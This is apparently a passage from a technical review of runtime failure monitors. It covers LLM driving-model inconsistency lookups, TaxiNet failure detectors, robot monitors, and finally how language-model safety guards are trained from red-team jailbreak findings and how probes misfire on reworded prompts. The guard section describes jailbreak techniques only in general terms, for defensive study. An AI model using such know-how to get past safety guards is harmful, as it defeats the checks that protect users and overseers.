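The sum and product for $H$ and $D$ run over the actions that occur among the answers. The constant $\eta$, about 3.05, makes $D$ equal 1 when all five answers differ. Both functions are 0 when all five agree, but $D$ rises faster as the answers start to differ. If three answers say "accelerate" and two say "slow down", $D$ is 0.73 and $H$ is about 0.42. $L$ measures something different because it depends on the simulator's reward, which favours speed and penalises collisions. Unlike $H$ and $D$, it needs a reward model.

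The adversary's reward for an edit is the change it causes in undesirability $U$, $r_k = U(s_k) - U(s_{k-1})$, where $s_k$ is the prompt setting after $k$ edits and $U(s_0) = 0$. The rewards for a sequence of edits add up to the undesirability of the last setting. Unlike the standard reward for adaptive stress testing, this reward has no term for likelihood, so nothing steers the search toward common sensor faults over rare ones.

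A tree search tries sequences of edits and concentrates on those that have been successful. It stores every setting it visits, with the five answers, in a tree for one scenario. Chakraborty and colleagues built such trees for three openly available models (Llama, Dolphin and Qwen) on 20 scenarios, chosen so that their descriptions differed as much as possible. The "Whole" trees covered the entire space of settings in 1,000 search iterations. Two smaller kinds visited about 60 settings, a quarter of the space. The "Shallow" trees used 100 iterations and at most five edits, and the "Deep" trees used 64 iterations and up to seven edits.

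The partial trees gave similar overall results. Llama gave three or more different actions at 61% of the visited settings in the whole trees built with $H$, and at 61% to 64% in the partial trees. The figures were 53% and 51% to 54% for Dolphin, and 24% and 18% to 27% for Qwen. The partial trees were worse at finding settings where the model consistently chose one action under one prompt and a different action under another. Those settings matter for safety because, if losing a sensor switches the model from one consistent action to another, its output shows no uncertainty in either state.

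The effect of an individual edit depended on the setting. In one Llama tree, deleting the lane details raised $D$ from 0 to 0.94 at one setting and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 at another. Neighbouring results are a poor guide to an untested case, as in Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian tests. This is a drawback of storing only a quarter of the settings.

### Predicting inconsistent answers from the nearest tree

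At runtime, an embedding model converts the description of the new scenario into a list of numbers, called a vector, that is close to the vectors of similar texts. The monitor compares this vector with those of the 20 stored descriptions and retrieves the tree whose description has the highest cosine similarity. It then takes the five settings in that tree where the answers varied least and computes the entropy of the stored answers. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the monitor predicts that the driving model will be uncertain in the new scenario. The monitor doesn't call the driving model again, so it needs much less computation than sampling several answers at every time step.

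To check the predictions, Chakraborty and colleagues queried the model in the new scenario under the same five settings and labelled the time step "uncertain" if three or more different actions appeared. The table gives their results for trees built with $H$. AUROC is in percent, so 50 is chance.

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with 33 test steps for Llama, 60 for Dolphin and 45 for Qwen. The figures are also consistent with an AUROC computed from yes-or-no predictions at a single threshold. In that case, AUROC equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR})$, so the recall can be calculated. The "constant guess" always gives the more common answer.

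| Model and trees | Steps labelled uncertain | AUROC | False-positive rate | Implied recall | Correct predictions: lookup / constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Whole | 84.8% | 63.2 | 20.0% | 46% | 17 / 28 of 33 |
| Llama, Deep | 90.9% | 45.0 | 100.0% | 90% | 27 / 30 of 33 |
| Llama, Shallow | 81.8% | 87.9 | 16.6% | 93% | 30 / 27 of 33 |
| Dolphin, Whole | 66.6% | 56.2 | 40.0% | 53% | 33 / 40 of 60 |
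| Dolphin, Deep | 81.6% | 73.0 | 9.0% | 55% | 37 / 49 of 60 |
| Dolphin, Shallow | 80.0% | 66.6 | 16.6% | 50% | 34 / 48 of 60 |
| Qwen, Whole | 57.7% | 85.1 | 10.5% | 81% | 38 / 26 of 45 |
| Qwen, Deep | 31.1% | 68.5 | 12.9% | 50% | 34 / 31 of 45 |
| Qwen, Shallow | 46.6% | 73.2 | 25.0% | 71% | 33 / 24 of 45 |

The AUROC ranges from 45.0, slightly worse than chance, to 87.9, and both extremes are Llama's. Only five, three and six of Llama's test steps were free of uncertainty for the three kinds of tree, respectively. The false-positive rate of 100% is therefore three false alarms out of three, and the rate of 16.6% is one out of six. Differences based on so few cases are weak evidence about which kind of tree is better.

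The predicted event was also very common. For Llama and Dolphin it occurred at two thirds to nine tenths of the steps, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would usually have been right, and more often than the lookup in five of the six rows for these models. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how little the lookup adds for models that are inconsistent nearly everywhere. For Qwen, the most consistent of the three models, the lookup beat the constant guess with every kind of tree. With Whole trees it caught 21 of 26 uncertain steps and raised false alarms at 2 of the other 19.

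In a second set of results, from trees built with $D$, AUROC ranges from 46.9 to 86.6, but the ranking of the configurations changes. Llama with Shallow trees falls from 87.9 to 51.6, while Qwen with Deep trees rises from 68.5 to 86.6. Some of the change is probably due to chance. The task also differs from row to row because the labels depend on which five settings the retrieved tree supplies, which is why the share of uncertain steps for Qwen ranges from 31.1% to 57.7%.

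The lookup predicts how inconsistent the model's choices are. A model that accelerates into the car ahead five times out of five counts as certain, while one that varies between two safe manoeuvres and carrying on counts as uncertain. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested Qwen's driving over ten episodes, using prompts that the stored trees had marked as desirable or undesirable. With trees built on $H$, the two kinds of prompt made no clear difference to the driving reward. With trees built on $L$, the "desirable" prompts earned high rewards at individual steps but also led to crashes, because the model drove too fast. Prompts meant to cause crashes did not do so consistently, which the researchers attributed to having only 20 stored scenarios.

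The claims about runtime use have become more modest. The October 2025 abstract says that the offline results can help "to inform real-time trust assessments of an LLM". The version accepted for ACL Findings (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2026) instead describes using them to "proactively understand potential failures that may arise at runtime". The later description fits the evidence better. The trees show where a particular model's answers are unstable, which can help an engineer choose a model or rewrite a prompt. The evidence for using them as a trust score in a moving car covers only a few dozen time steps per model and an event that isn't a crash.

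### When no stored scenario is close

A nearest-neighbour lookup always returns the closest stored scenario, even if it is far from the current situation. Suppose a map holds three scenarios, each embedded as three numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem.

| Stored scenario | Vector | Entropy of stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: a car merges just ahead | (1, 0, 0) | 0.83 |
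| B: the road ahead is clear | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 |
| C: a slow lorry is some way ahead | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.31 |

The monitor predicts uncertainty if the stored entropy is above 0.5. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product.

A van now cuts in from the left, and the embedding of this scenario is (0.96, 0.28, 0). Its similarity to A is 0.96, to B 0.28 and to C 0.80. The monitor retrieves A, reads an entropy of 0.83 and raises the alarm, which seems reasonable.

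Later, a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The map contains nothing like this. The scene's embedding is (0, 0.28, 0.96), which gives similarities of 0 to A, 0.28 to B and about 0.22 to C. The nearest scenario is B, the clear road, which has an entropy of 0. The monitor therefore reports that the driving model will be consistent, even though B has almost nothing in common with the scene.

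A minimum similarity of, say, 0.7 would fix this example. The first query would pass, and for the second the monitor would return "no relevant entry" instead of a risk. The system then needs a policy for that third answer, such as slowing down or relying on another monitor. Treating it as "no alarm" would bring back the original error. The runtime rule that Chakraborty and colleagues describe takes the most similar tree, and they acknowledge that it may be uninformative when a scenario is very different from those stored.

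The similarity cut-off is hard to choose because the driving descriptions follow a template. They use the same sentences with different numbers, so even unrelated scenes probably have quite similar embeddings. A gap of 8 metres and one of 38 metres differ by a single character in the text, though a driver would treat them very differently. A developer would have to set the cut-off by checking, on held-out scenarios, how quickly the predictions get worse as similarity falls.

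Some monitors have had a rule of this kind from the start. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons in a layer are on and which are off for each training image. At runtime, the monitor rejects an input if its pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than $\kappa$ neurons. With stored patterns 10110 and 10010 and $\kappa = 1$, the pattern 10111 passes because it differs from the first in only one neuron. The monitor rejects 01101, which differs from the first in four neurons and from the second in five. A compact encoding of the stored patterns keeps the running time of the check proportional to the number of neurons. A failure lookup has to predict failures as well as refuse inputs unlike anything stored, and this monitor can only refuse because it has no record of failures.

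### Compressing the map into rules

An alternative is to fit a small set of rules to the stored results and use only those rules at runtime. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. The aim is an operating-domain monitor whose domain comes from simulated successes and failures instead of a designer's specification.

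The labels come from a formal requirement. If CTE is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, the requirement is

$$\varphi = \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(\text{CTE} < 2.5).$$

The requirement is that the aircraft come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within ten seconds and then stay that close. Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations with varying weather, time of day and starting position, and checked the requirement at every time step. To leave time for someone to take over, they skipped the five steps after each moment and labelled the moment safe if the requirement held in at least eight of the next ten.

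Next they removed everything the aircraft could not observe reliably in use. They also left out the camera images and the network's own output, because the monitor is supposed to check those. Two moments with different labels can have identical remaining signals. A developer can then call both moments unsafe, which is cautious, or average the two outcomes. Finally, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". They weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous moments, though it would also raise more false alarms.

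The first tree used only weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and six in the evening in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. Alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, always near the markers 1,000 feet down, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree couldn't react to skid marks because none of its inputs described them. Torfah and colleagues added a signal for skid marks over the last ten steps and fitted a second tree. It switched to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on a marked stretch, and switched back once the aircraft was past it. They show this with example runs and give no recall or false-positive rate, so the second tree's accuracy can't be compared with that of the language-model lookup.

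### Coverage, readability and cost

Rules need far fewer tests than an exhaustive table. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of the TaxiNet signals, with 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and a yes-or-no flag for skid marks, has 6,144 combinations. Excluding skid marks leaves 3,072. Each simulation keeps those remaining conditions fixed, so 500 simulations can cover at most 16% of the 3,072 combinations. The tree generalises to untested combinations, so a rule for clear afternoons applies to every starting position, even those that were never simulated.

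However, this generalisation has no limit. The simulations covered only six in the morning to six in the evening. A tree that splits the day at noon would treat nine at night as afternoon, and could classify a cloudy night as safe even though no night was simulated. A lookup that requires a minimum similarity to a stored case can decline to classify such a situation. A developer can add a range check for each signal to the tree, which would catch nine at night but miss an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

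The usual argument for rules is that people can read them, and the shadow example supports it. An engineer who reads "clear weather, afternoon" knows which conditions to investigate, and retraining TaxiNet on images from those conditions removed the problem. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, fitted trees to predict, one second ahead, whether a simulated car would hit a parked one. After each of 50 rounds, the monitor's mistakes were added to the training data. In the simplest scenario, the cars collided exactly when they shared a lane, so the tree needed only one test. In a less artificial scenario, the tree grew from 133 to 213 nodes, too many to print legibly, while collisions fell to almost none. In the third, the car pulled out from behind the parked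 one, and in some rounds the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run.

The explanation from a lookup is a particular stored scenario and the answers the model gave in it. This stays readable however large the map becomes, but an engineer still has to work out the cause from the example.

Both methods take little computation at runtime. A tree checks a few signals the system already has. A lookup computes an embedding and compares it with each stored scenario, which is trivial for 20 scenarios, though Torfah and colleagues warn that huge tables can be a problem on embedded hardware. Building the map takes more computation. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that 20 trees for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 would take 9 million input tokens and 4.5 million output tokens, or $95 at September 2025 prices. That is a small sum, but it covers only 20 scenarios for one model. They also found that models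 react too differently for one to substitute for another, so a new model needs a new map.

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, combine the two approaches. Their monitor for a car's camera system groups past conditions into clusters, each with a prototype such as "clear weather, city street, daytime, image contrast 0.67", and attaches a rule to each prototype that predicts whether the perception system will make an error. New conditions $\mathbf{o}$ belong to the cluster with prototype $\mathbf{p}_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ to the degree

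$$\mu_k(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}.$$

The degree is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma_k$ and 0.1 at $3\sigma_k$. An engineer can read the prototypes as examples and the rules as general statements. During training, conditions that fit no existing cluster start a new one, so the map can grow without a complete refit. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the driving data they tested, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did, without reducing availability.

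They also attach a margin of error to each cluster's failure rate, which a plain lookup or tree usually lacks. If a cluster holds 100 past cases and 5 were errors, the rate is 5%, but the 95% margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be above 9%. However, $\mu_k$ never reaches zero, so even very strange conditions belong to every cluster to some small degree, and the developer still has to choose a threshold below which membership doesn't count.

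## Training failure detectors for robots and vehicles on mined failures

A lookup or a rule can use only the conditions that someone thought to record, such as cloud cover or the gap to the next car. A trained detector uses the camera image, so it can pick up warning signs that nobody listed. Training it requires many images labelled by whether they lead to failure, and a failure search can supply those labels automatically.

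Somil Bansal's research group has published the clearest complete example, which uses the taxiing aircraft that mistook a side strip for the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal developed the failure search in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal trained a detector on the search results in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), and Chakraborty and colleagues extended both steps in their 2024 runway study.

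### Computing which states lead off the runway

The aircraft's state $x$ consists of its distance $p_x$ from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading $\theta$. The controller's network, TaxiNet, estimates $p_x$ and $\theta$ from a camera image, and a fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering command:

$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}).$$

On the main test runway, the aircraft has failed once it is 10 metres or more from the centreline. Let $\zeta^{\pi}_{x,d}(\tau)$ be the state that the aircraft reaches after $\tau$ seconds if it starts at $x$ under controller $\pi$, with time of day and cloud cover $d$. The failure set contains every starting point from which the aircraft leaves the runway within $T$ seconds:

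$$\mathcal{V}_\pi = \{(x,d) : |p_x| \ge 10 \text{ at } \zeta^{\pi}_{x,d}(\tau) \text{ for some } \tau \in [0,T]\}.$$

Gupta and colleagues set $T$ to 8 seconds, and Chakraborty and colleagues set it to 10. To make training data, they pick states and conditions at random and render the image $I$ that the camera would see. They then label each image automatically, with $y = 1$ if $(x,d)$ lies in $\mathcal{V}_\pi$ and $y = 0$ otherwise.

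The efficient part is how they compute the set. Each state has a margin $l(x) = 10 - |p_x|$, the distance left before the edge. In a simplified version with discrete time steps, the worst margin on the path from $x$ is

$$V_k(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\ V_{k-1}(x')\,\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $k$ the number of steps left. Suppose the controller takes the aircraft from A, with a margin of 4 metres, to B, with 2 metres, and then to C, which is 1 metre off the runway. The value at C is −1, so the values at B and A are also −1, and all three belong to the failure set. Any other path that passes through B can reuse B's result.

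The method therefore needs only one image per sampled state, while a simulation renders new images at every step of every run. Chakraborty and colleagues needed about 15 hours for roughly a million samples, mostly to render images and run TaxiNet. They estimate that a million separate simulations at six seconds each would take about 70 days.

Chakraborty and Bansal stored the values on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 2024 study instead trains a second neural network to approximate the values across times of day and cloud conditions. This saves only a modest amount of time on this small problem, since a grid would have taken about 19 hours, and any errors in the approximation carry over to the labels. The study also needed a separate network for each runway, because training a single one for all five was unstable.

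Random testing tends to miss failures like the side-strip one, which took Chakraborty and Bansal an average of 145 random simulations to find once. They confirmed the cause by covering the strip with a runway-coloured patch, after which the aircraft taxied successfully from the same position. They also pasted the bright morning strip into night images, and TaxiNet's position error shrank as they dimmed it.

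### Why a perception error is not the same as a system failure

Labeling an image a failure whenever TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than some threshold takes much less work. Gupta and colleagues compared these labels with those from the failure set and found that they sometimes disagreed. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states with large estimation errors and left it from some states with small ones. Changing the threshold did not remove the disagreements.

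The two kinds of label differ because an estimation error concerns a single image, while leaving the runway depends on a sequence of images and on how far the aircraft is from the runway's edge. An aircraft that is 8 metres from the centreline and points 20° outward at 5 metres per second drifts sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. It has little more than a second to turn back, so even a perfect estimate may come too late. Near the centreline, the controller has time to recover from a bad estimate if better images follow.

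The same mismatch occurs in driving. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that perception output can score well on common metrics and still contain errors that make a simulated car break driving rules. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore use a network, SPARQ, that scores the safety of a planned path rather than the accuracy of perception.

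Labels based on system failure depend on the speed, the steering formula, the width of the runway and the choice of $T$, so an engineer who changes only the steering formula can invalidate them. Labels based on perception error would still be valid after that change.

The runway researchers also tried two common signals of network uncertainty. The first, disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet, missed states where all five were confidently wrong and raised alarms near the centre of the runway, where the disagreement was harmless. The second, SCOD, flags inputs that differ from the training data in how they would change the network's weights. It missed many failures on one side of the runway. The comparison maps the flagged states but gives no recall or false-positive rates for these alternatives, so it shows clearly that their labels differ from the true failures, but not how much worse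 the resulting monitors would be.

### Detection on runways the detector had never seen

For training, Gupta and colleagues computed failure sets for three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They drew 20,000 states from each of the 12 conditions, which gave 240,000 images, and trained a standard image classifier on them in about an hour. They then tested the classifier in the late afternoon, which was missing from the training data, on the same three runways and on two new ones.

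Chakraborty and colleagues repeated this with their newer failure sets. They report results at an ordinary threshold of 0.5 and at a more cautious one, set using a statistical method called conformal prediction to catch 99.5% of failures. Each cell below gives recall, then accuracy, in percent, averaged over clear and overcast skies.

| Test runway | 2023 detector | 2024 detector, ordinary threshold | 2024 detector, cautious threshold |
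|---|---|---|---|
| Three training runways | 94.0 / 97.5 | 98.3 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 95.9 |
| Newark (new) | 95.3 / 96.5 | 96.0 / 95.0 | 98.5 / 90.1 |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.5 / 90.2 | 99.6 / 83.5 | 99.9 / 71.2 |

The detectors clearly learned something that carries over to new runways, but their thresholds carried over less well. At Newark, the cautious threshold missed its recall target by a percentage point. At San Francisco, it caught almost every failure but misclassified 29% of the images. Nearly all of those errors were therefore false alarms, so the detector must have flagged more than a quarter of the safe images.

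Those rates come from states spread across the runway's width, including many near the edge. A real aircraft spends most of its time close to the centreline, so an operator can't tell from the table how often the alarm would sound on an ordinary taxi run. All the tests also took place in the simulator that produced the training images.

The detector flagged images with misleading side markings, a problem the researchers had previously found only by examining failures by hand. It also flagged one view by day but not at night, when lights along the centreline help TaxiNet find its position. But it often missed failures caused by yellow lines on one test runway, because none of the training runways had them. It also made mistakes at the boundary of the failure set, where two nearly identical images can have opposite labels.

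The training data also did not include images altered by an attacker. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tests a different kind of safety filter on a similar TaxiNet task. The filter computes a range of positions the aircraft could be in, given a possible attack, and chooses a steering command that is safe across that range. In the published example, small changes to the image cause the aircraft to leave the runway without the filter but not with it.

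### How much the fallback saves

Each time the detector flags an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. The normal controller resumes when the detector stops flagging images. In one test case, the failure set originally filled 25.75% of the state space. The detector and fallback reduced this to 18.24% in the 2023 study and to 14.83% in the 2024 study, a 42% reduction from the original.

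The fallback brakes the aircraft very gently. The full pipeline runs at 25 images a second, so if every image triggers the fallback, the aircraft loses 0.25 metres per second each second. From 5 metres per second, it would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The failure set covers only the next 8 or 10 seconds, so an aircraft that leaves the runway after 12 seconds counts as safe. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from delaying failures rather than preventing them.

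Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that replaces TaxiNet's estimates with noisy GPS readings. Their map shows a much smaller failure set, though they don't quantify it.

Better detection doesn't help when the fallback is the limiting factor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated driving missions that failed despite a monitor. In all 30, the fallback had started but was not enough, often because dense traffic left little room to recover.

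Another option is to correct the perception output rather than raise an alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports on 54 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator that the car completed safely with perfect perception. With its real perception module, the car failed 45 of them. Runtime correction prevented 33 of those failures. In the other 12, the car's true state fell outside the range predicted from offline data, so the safety guarantee no longer applied.

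### Retraining the controller changes the failure set

Developers can also use the mined failures to improve the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues took failure images from clear mornings and nights on one runway and paired each with the aircraft's true position and heading. They added these to TaxiNet's original training data, with extra copies of the failure images to give them enough weight in training, and retrained the network. Retraining shrank the failure set by 20%. On a second runway, TaxiNet's average error over 125 random runs fell by 10%.

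The improvement was uneven. On the second runway, the retrained controller did worse than the original from some positions. It also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature missing from the added images.

The old failure set is now out of date, because $\mathcal{V}_\pi$ describes one particular controller $\pi$. If the set has shrunk by 20%, at least a fifth of the states it contained are now safe, and a detector trained on the old labels will tend to raise false alarms there. It will also tend to miss states that have become dangerous. The sensible order is to retrain the controller, repeat the 15-hour computation of the failure set, and then train the detector.

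Networks that share a name can fail differently. The aircraft's shadow misled the TaxiNet that Torfah and colleagues tested. The shadow also appears in Chakraborty and colleagues' evening images, but it had little effect on their controller. A detector built from one network's failures could easily be wrong about the other's.

Some newer safety filters avoid this dependence by defining failure differently. *AnySafe* (2025) and *When World Models Lie* (2026) describe filters that use a world model, a network trained on a robot's experience to predict what its actions will lead to. They compute the failure set within that model's internal representation $z$, using

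$$V(z) = \sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{s \ge 0}\ l\big(\xi_z^{\pi}(s)\big),$$

where $\xi_z^{\pi}(s)$ is the predicted situation after time $s$ under policy $\pi$. The supremum means that a state counts as a failure only if even the safest possible policy would fail from there.

An aircraft that is about to follow the side strip would not yet be in this set, because a good pilot could still steer it back. It would enter the set later, as it ran out of room. Retraining the ordinary controller doesn't change the set, which helps keep a monitor valid. But the filter needs a near-optimal safety policy that can take over late, and it is only as accurate as the world model's predictions.

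### Robot monitors that need few failures or none

Developers can also use mined failures to decide what to monitor, without training a detector on them. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They combined familiar verbs and objects into 87 new instructions, of which 24 were feasible. No model completed any of the 24. One model often carried out a task from its training instead of the one requested.

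A map like this contains no successes to contrast with the failures. But it did suggest a useful signal, because the models' visual attention often went to different objects in failed runs than in successful ones. Darwish and colleagues built a monitor that compares attention on the named objects, other objects and the gripper with that in a recording of a successful run. It allows for differences in speed and stops the robot if the mismatch lasts three seconds. They set its threshold using only successful runs.

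They evaluated the monitor on rewordings of ten familiar tasks. It stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones, with median stopping times of 5 to 12 seconds in runs of up to 20 seconds. A probe trained on labelled failures caught 73% to 100% of failed runs at similar false-stop rates. The monitor did better on three models and the probe on one, so failure labels brought no clear advantage in this test. The samples are small, and the monitor's 100% comes from only 11 failed runs. In most of the failures the monitor missed, the robot attended to the right object but fumbled it.

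These robot results come from simulation. *ReAP* (2026) reports the balanced accuracy of its monitor on real robots. This measure averages recall and the share of non-failures that the monitor correctly passes, and chance performance is 0.5. The monitor scored 0.71 on folding cloth, 0.80 on picking cubes and 0.90 on stacking plates, so performance varied a lot even among three tabletop tasks.

### Searching for the monitor's own errors

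The runway detector missed the yellow lines because its training data had a gap. Collecting more failures of kinds that the detector already catches would not fill it. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, therefore search for situations where the monitor is wrong, whether or not the car crashes. (The lead author is a different Cheng from the one who wrote about monitoring neuron patterns.)

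Their monitor watches the Apollo driving software in CARLA. It reads the messages from four parts of the software: the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands. From the last five frames, a quarter of a second, a small network estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. If the collision happens at time $\tau_{\text{col}}$, the label for a frame at time $\tau_t$ is

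$$y_t = \mathbb{1}\{0 < \tau_{\text{col}} - \tau_t \le 3\}.$$

Cheng and colleagues tested two types of scenario. In one, six other vehicles cut in and brake on a highway. In the other, five vehicles cross or merge at an intersection without protected turns. They trained an initial monitor on six hours of randomly chosen drives for each type, and set its thresholds on separate drives to give false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

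At the 5% setting, the initial monitor recognised 48.9% of dangerous highway frames, 37.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. At the intersection it recognised 64.8%, a gain of 29.8 points. The alternatives were two rules based on distances and speeds, and a network that flags unusual messages. These gains came from the monitor's design, since no search for its errors had yet been run.

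The detector's median warning came 4.2 seconds before a collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection. It raised at least one alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision, and in 98 of 99 at the intersection. But the published precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe highway drives and 26 of the 33 safe intersection drives. An average highway drive contains about 430 frames, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate per frame has many chances to raise a false alarm.

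This also casts some doubt on the warning times. The monitor learned to recognise the last three seconds before a collision, yet half of its highway warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before one. Some of these may be real early signs, but the monitor also raised alarms in most safe drives, so others probably came before a collision by chance.

The search for errors then starts from the initial monitor. For each past drive $x$ with $n$ frames, the algorithm computes the monitor's average error,

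$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_t - y_t|,$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted risk. It then picks a past drive at random and looks at the errors on similar drives, rescaled across all drives. If their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are high, it probably creates a new drive nearby. Otherwise, it probably draws one from anywhere in the scenario space. The chance of staying nearby is $\mu + \sigma$ divided by the highest such sum among past drives.

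Suppose three neighbouring drives have errors of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.36, which add up to 0.96. If the highest sum is 1.2, the algorithm stays nearby with a probability of 0.96/1.2, or 80%. For three neighbours with errors of 0.1 each, the probability is 8%. The sum includes the standard deviation because a mix of good and bad predictions suggests that small changes in the scenario can expose new mistakes.

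After every 20 new drives, the algorithm retrains the monitor and recomputes all the errors. Cheng and colleagues ran this loop for six hours per scenario type. The table's false-positive rates on the test drives are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Scenario and target false-positive rate | Recall before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
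|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 48.9%, 56.4% | 7.0%, 6.8% |
| Highway, 1% | 25.0%, 32.3% | 1.9%, 1.9% |
| Intersection, 5% | 64.8%, 75.0% | 4.8%, 6.2% |
| Intersection, 1% | 25.2%, 48.4% | 0.7%, 1.6% |

On the highway, recall rose by about seven points with no increase in false alarms. Recall rose more at the intersection, but part of that gain came from a higher false-positive rate. Ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.918 to 0.943, so the higher false-positive rate doesn't explain the whole gain.

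Cheng and colleagues gave the same six hours to two other searches, one that chose drives at random and one that looked for collisions. They compared the results by F1, which combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$. On a harder test made from dangerous frames that the initial monitor had missed, the error-seeking search beat the better of these two by 5.7 to 13.2 points. The largest gain was on the highway at the 1% setting, where its F1 was 25.7%, compared with 12.5% for the collision-seeking search.

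The margins were smaller on the ordinary test drives. At the 5% setting on the highway, F1 was 30.1% for the initial monitor and 34.4% after the search for errors. Adding six more hours of random drives instead left F1 at 30.0%, and searching for collisions lowered it to 28.4%. The choice of monitor also matters. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same search for errors to the network that flags unusual messages, that network barely improved.

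At the 5% setting, the monitor still missed about two thirds of the hard highway frames and half of the hard intersection frames after the search. Cheng and colleagues tested one driving system on two types of scenario, entirely in simulation, and counted only collisions as failures. Like the collision searches, this search can explore only the parameters its designers provide, 20 for the highway and 10 for the intersection.

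## Building language-model guards from red-team findings

A request to a language model cannot be defined by a few numbers, as a simulated driving scenario can. Developers who want a guard to recognise more than the exact attacks their red team logged therefore describe the failures in words and generate new examples from the description.

### From found attacks to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes in detail how to build a guard. The developers first write a constitution, which is a list of the categories of content they want to block or allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests across these categories, along with harmful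 and harmless answers.

In the next step, Sharma and colleagues use red-team findings to vary the generated requests. They apply known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording a prompt so that a model ignores its safety training, and also translate and paraphrase the requests. They then give a language model descriptions of known techniques and have it write new attacks, including very long and multi-turn ones. If a red team has found 20 techniques and there are 500 harmful requests generated from the constitution, combining them gives up to 10,000 attacks, most of which no tester has written. Recall generally rose as the researchers added more data and more kinds of variation.

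The guard also needs harmless examples that resemble the attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues call these "hard negatives" in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their guard looks for requests to help with cyberattacks, so the hard negatives include requests to explain a famous data breach or to check code for vulnerabilities. Others are long conversations that seem to be heading towards an attack but never include one.

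Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes trained without matched examples had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased. They trained the probes to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary ones, then replaced the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new sentences as harmless, but 83% to 100% after a language model reworded them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

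Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models as classifiers. They capped the false-positive rate on two public prompt collections and chose the thresholds with the highest recall under those caps. Their test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the model without a guard.

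That is good evidence of generalisation to new techniques, with two reservations. All the attempts pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test provides little evidence about new topics. Also, although the classifiers were not trained on the held-out attempts, the thresholds may have been fitted to them, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on their jailbreak collection, which seems to have included those attempts.

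The training and test data also need to be split carefully. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, sent each red-team question to 16 language models and collected 563,216 prompt-response pairs. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. A random split would have put answers to the same question in both sets, and a classifier could then have scored well by remembering questions.

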